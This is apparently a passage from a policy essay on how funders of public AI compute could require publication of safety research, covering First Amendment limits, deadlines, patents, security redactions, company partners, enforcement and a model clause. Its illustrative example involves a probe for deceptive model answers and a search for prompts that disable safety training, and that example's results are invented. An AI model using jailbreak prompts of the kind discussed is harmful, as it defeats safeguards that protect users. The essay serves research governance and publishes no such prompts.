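US law gives another reason not to cover all of a company's research. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court limited how far conditions on federal funding can reach. Congress had offered money to organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. They could not use the money to promote the legalisation of prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The organisations challenged the second condition, and the Court struck it down six to two under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

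Chief Justice John Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what a programme pays for and conditions that use its funding to control what recipients say outside the programme. Congress can choose which activities to fund, and an organisation that dislikes the terms can normally decline. But an organisation that had adopted the required policy could not contradict it even when spending its own money. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the government may choose partners who share its aims.

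The government can probably require a developer to publish the results of a publicly supported project without violating the Constitution, because open results are part of what the programme funds. Requiring the developer to publish all of its safety research in return for one allocation would be much closer to the condition the Court rejected, because the developer would have to disclose work that the government had not supported.

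The comparison is imperfect because the rejected condition required organisations to profess a belief, whereas a publication condition requires them to disclose facts. US courts have accepted some duties to disclose facts, for example in advertising. A court might therefore allow a somewhat broader condition, such as one that also covered the company's earlier tests of the same model. The government could also define the programme more broadly from the start. If it leased land for an AI data centre, a duty to publish safety tests of the models trained there would be easier to defend than a duty that covered models trained elsewhere.

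Lawmakers can also require disclosure without offering anything in return. Under Senate Bill 53, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such laws must pass their own First Amendment tests, but a developer cannot avoid them by declining public compute.

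### Methods, results, code and failures

If a condition requires only "results", the funder and researchers may dispute what the word covers. The funder could specify a paper, a paper with code, or a full record of the project. For safety research, the full record is worth the extra effort because other developers may rely on the findings to decide whether a model is safe to release.

The description of the methods should be detailed enough for a competent outsider to repeat the work. For the probe, this means explaining which parts of the model it reads, how the team trained it and how they decided which answers were deceptive. The evaluation results should include the scores from every planned test, the number of trials and the scoring rules.

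Failed experiments matter because a team that reports only its successes can make a useless method look good. If a probe doesn't work at all, but each test has a 5 percent chance of a positive result by luck, then across 20 independent tests:

chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

A reader who saw only the successful test would be badly misled. A full paper on each failure would take too long, but the team could explain in half a page what it tried, what happened and why it stopped.

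A publication condition is harder to write for code because some open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, also give users rights to the contributor's patents, which may be more than a university or company wants to give away. The funder could instead require a licence that lets other researchers read, run and modify the code for research. This would reduce the conflict with Bayh-Dole that Ho and colleagues identified, though companies would have less freedom to build on the code.

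The team should also share the labels it creates, in this case the record of which answers were honest and which were deceptive. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that labelling takes a quarter of the time needed to build a machine-learning model. Shared labels would save other teams much of that work, but a company may want to keep them private for the same reason.

The condition should not require the company to release its model weights. Few frontier developers would join if it did, and outsiders can learn a lot without the weights. The funder could ask the team to run at least one main experiment on a model that anyone can download. Other researchers could then repeat that experiment, though they would still have to trust the team's account of the company's model.

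### Deadlines and patents

It is safer to set a publication deadline that runs only from the end of the computing than one that runs from a paper's acceptance, because a team could avoid the latter by never submitting a paper. Six months would give most teams time to analyse their results and post a report online, and they could still submit it to a journal or conference afterwards. A year would be easier for teams, but by then developers might have replaced the models they studied.

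Patents justify a short delay at most, since a team can publish as soon as it has filed its application. The US National Institutes of Health advised in 1999 that 30 to 60 days was generally a reasonable delay for this purpose. A funder could allow one extension of 60 days and limit it to the parts of the report that reveal the invention, so that the evaluation results would normally still come out on time.

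Academic researchers may not care much about the extension. Ho and colleagues describe a survey in which 85 percent of computer science and electrical engineering professors did not rank patent rights among their top four reasons for doing research. University patent offices and company partners are more likely to want it.

### A narrow security exception

Some safety findings could help people cause harm, so the condition needs an exception. An exception for anything "sensitive" could let a company hide embarrassing test results. A narrower exception would cover only details that would materially help someone cause serious harm, such as the exact prompts that make a model assist with a weapon. The team would still have to publish that the problem existed, how common it was and how they tested for it.

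Senate Bill 53 offers a partial model. A developer may redact the documents it has to publish, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. This model would need changes to suit public compute, because the developer makes the redactions itself and may make them to protect trade secrets.

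The recipient, the funder or an outside reviewer could decide whether the exception applies. The recipient knows the work best but has the most to gain from secrecy. Funding officials may lack the expertise to judge an attack on a language model. AISI has the expertise, and the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises it dedicated access to public compute. But AISI also runs a fund that frontier developers support, so its individual reviewers should have no financial link to the company in question.

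The reviewer should have a deadline too, perhaps 30 days. The Genesis Mission terms let a team share its results if officials don't reply in time. But if a passage contains a dangerous detail, it seems wiser to keep it private until the reviewer decides, because nobody can undo its publication. The rest of the report should still come out on schedule, with a note that a decision is pending.

A flaw in a model that people already use needs different treatment, because the danger may disappear once the developer fixes it. Google's security team, Project Zero, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. A similar period would suit most flaws in AI models. Some may be impossible to fix completely, in which case the reviewer could extend the delay for the dangerous details.

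### Joint work with a company

If the condition applied only to the university, the company might withhold the data from its own part of the project. But the company would probably not take part if the condition covered everything it brought. The best compromise is to protect what the company already had and publish what the project finds. In the example, the model's weights and training data would stay secret, but the probe's score on that model would be published.

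The partners have to list the company's confidential material before the research starts, because a company that could add to the list later would be tempted to add a bad result. The list could go in the formal collaboration agreement that UKRI's grant conditions already require, which sets out who owns and may exploit the results.

The company should be able to check the report for listed material, but not veto its publication. Thirty days is enough for the check, which should fit within the publication deadline. The partners also need to agree on whether the report will name the model. Researchers may be able to use a finding about "Model A", but customers and regulators need to know which product it concerns. If the model is unreleased, the team could leave out its name until the company launches it.

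Under UKRI's conditions, the university that receives a grant is responsible for making sure its partners comply. This is convenient for the funder, but it means the university could lose its funding if a partner company refuses to hand over data. The company should therefore sign the publication condition itself and accept a share of any penalty.

### Enforcement tools and compliance

A funder can enforce a publication condition by withholding future awards, paying in stages, charging for the computing time afterwards or publicly listing overdue results. There is little evidence from public compute programmes on which of these methods work. NSF has not reported how many NAIRR projects publish, and the first European prize had only four original winners. There is better data on research grants and clinical trials, but neither closely resembles AI research at a company.

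Withholding future awards works best on people who expect to apply again. UKRI stops grant payments and rejects new proposals from a project leader who fails to report a project's outputs. Since 2013, the NIH has delayed a grant's next year of funding if papers from the grant are not in its public archive. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, can also withhold money. Larivière and Sugimoto found in *Do authors comply when funders enforce open access to research?* (2018) that close to 90 percent of papers funded by the NIH and the Wellcome Trust were free to read, compared with much lower rates at several other funders.

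This suggests that financial penalties help, but medical researchers also have a well-established public archive, which makes compliance easier. The study measured whether published papers were free to read, so it could not show how many projects published nothing. A frontier developer that used public compute once, mainly to work with a particular professor, might not care about a second award.

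Staged payments give the funder leverage during the project. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears after teams submit milestone reports, and its funders may ask for a partial refund if a team cannot finish. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes the same payment schedule for its Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project. A computing centre can't provide machine hours in arrears because the team needs them to do the work, but it can release them in stages. It might hold back the last quarter of the hours until the team posts an interim summary. This would not give the centre leverage over the final report, since the team would have used all its hours by then.

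A funder can enforce grant conditions after a grant ends by reclaiming money. UKRI requires an expenditure statement, and sometimes a final report, within three months of the end of a grant. It recovers 20 percent of the grant's spending if either is late, and all of its payments if either is still missing six months after the grant ended. These automatic penalties do not apply to unpublished results, although UKRI can impose other sanctions for any breach. A university therefore has a clearer reason to submit its accounts on time than to publish its findings.

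A similar scale could apply to overdue publications, with the months counted from the missed deadline and the computing time priced in advance. A £625,000 bill might be ruinous for a university, but a frontier developer could treat it as a fee for keeping its results secret, much like the fee for proprietary use at a US national laboratory. The terms should therefore say that paying the charge does not cancel the duty to publish. The funder should also bill whichever partner caused the delay.

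A public register of overdue results costs little and may matter more to a company with a reputation to protect. California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the CalCompute entry in an official list of reports that state agencies owe, is a simple example from another field. The list has columns for the due date, the filing date and a link to the report. A compute programme could publish a similar list naming each project and every organisation involved.

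Clinical trials show that a register and a legal duty to report results are not enough without enforcement. US law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, usually within a year of completion, and allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre examined 4,209 trials in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). Sponsors had posted results for 41 percent of the trials on time and for 64 percent in total, and regulators had not yet fined anyone. Companies did better than universities and other non-government sponsors, which suggests that large firms can meet a reporting duty if they assign staff to it.

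### A model clause

These choices lead to a clause that fits on one page:

1. **Project.** This condition covers every experiment in the approved research plan, on whatever machine the recipients run it. It does not cover their other research.
2. **Outputs.** The recipients must publish, free of charge, their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, the results of every planned evaluation, the code and labels they created, and a short account of each failed or abandoned experiment.
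3. **Deadline.** The recipients must publish within six months of the end of computing access. The funder may allow one extension of up to 60 days for material that reveals an invention, so that a recipient can apply for a patent.
4. **Security.** The recipients may withhold a detail only if the independent reviewer finds that it would materially help someone cause serious harm. The reviewer must decide within 30 days and reconsider the decision every six months. The recipients must publicly describe what they withheld and why, as far as is safe. They may also withhold details of a flaw in a model already in use for up to 90 days while its developer fixes it.
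5. **Partners.** Every organisation that contributes staff, models or data must sign this condition. A partner may protect existing material that it listed before the project began. It has 30 days to check a draft for that material but may not veto the publication of results.
6. **Remedies.** The funder will release the last quarter of the computing time after the recipients post an interim summary. It will list overdue outputs on a public register and reject new proposals from the organisation responsible. It will charge that organisation 20 percent of the value of the computing time after three months and the full value after six. Payment does not end the duty to publish.

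In the example, the university and the company have access to the machine from 1 March to 31 August 2027, so they must publish by 29 February 2028. The table shows how the clause would apply to four experiments with invented results.

| Experiment | Result | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Test the probe on an open model | It detects 90 percent of deceptive answers | Publish the methods, scores, code and labels by 29 February 2028, or by 29 April for any part that reveals an invention and receives the patent extension |
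| Test the probe on the company's unreleased model | It misses 40 percent of deceptive answers | Publish the score by 29 February, but the weights stay secret |
| Look for prompts that switch off the model's safety training | On 1 August 2027, the team finds some that also work on the company's public model | Give the company until 30 October to fix the flaw, then publish the prompts by 29 February unless the reviewer finds that they would still help someone cause serious harm |
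| Test the probe in other languages | The team runs out of time | Publish a half-page account by 29 February |

The company may dislike the second result, because it shows that an important safety method works poorly on its next product. It can check the draft for the material it listed, but the score is not on that list. If it holds back the data, its name goes on the register in March 2028, and it owes £125,000 at the end of May and another £500,000 at the end of August.

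Those sums are too small to worry a frontier developer. The university is likely to be more effective, since its researchers want a paper and the company has already agreed not to veto one. A funder should therefore make sure the university holds its own copy of the results throughout the project. The company might refuse these terms, because the computing time alone is worth little to it, but it may accept them in order to work with the university's researchers.

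### How a condition fails in practice

A team can meet the deadline with a paper that other researchers can't use. The paper might report that the probe "detects most deceptive answers" but leave out the test questions or the scoring method. An official who checked only that a paper existed would record full compliance. To catch this, the funder could reserve 1 percent of the award (2,000 GPU-hours, or about £6,000 of computing time) for another team to repeat the main experiment on the open model. If the second team couldn't tell from the paper how to do this, the first would have to supply the missing details.

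Delay is harder to recognise because each reason for it may be sensible. The company's lawyers may ask for more time, a journal may request another experiment, and the lead researcher may change jobs. Two years later, other developers may still not have seen the findings, even though nobody has refused to publish them. The model clause limits delay by allowing only one patent extension and accepting a report posted online as publication. The funder still has to enforce the deadline, even when a respected university has a good excuse for missing it.

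The company might also move the most revealing work to its own machines. In the example, it could develop the probe on the public computer, drop the planned test on its unreleased model and run it privately after the project ends. The computing centre might notice that the team had used far fewer hours than it requested. The clause would require the team to report the abandoned experiment, and the funder could ask whether any partner had run it elsewhere or planned to.

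A careful company could avoid even that question by leaving the test out of its research plan, since the funder cannot make it publish a test that was never part of the project. The funder can reduce this risk before making the award, while it still has some leverage, by asking reviewers which obvious safety tests are missing from the proposal. If the company refuses to add them, the funder can give the computing time to another team.
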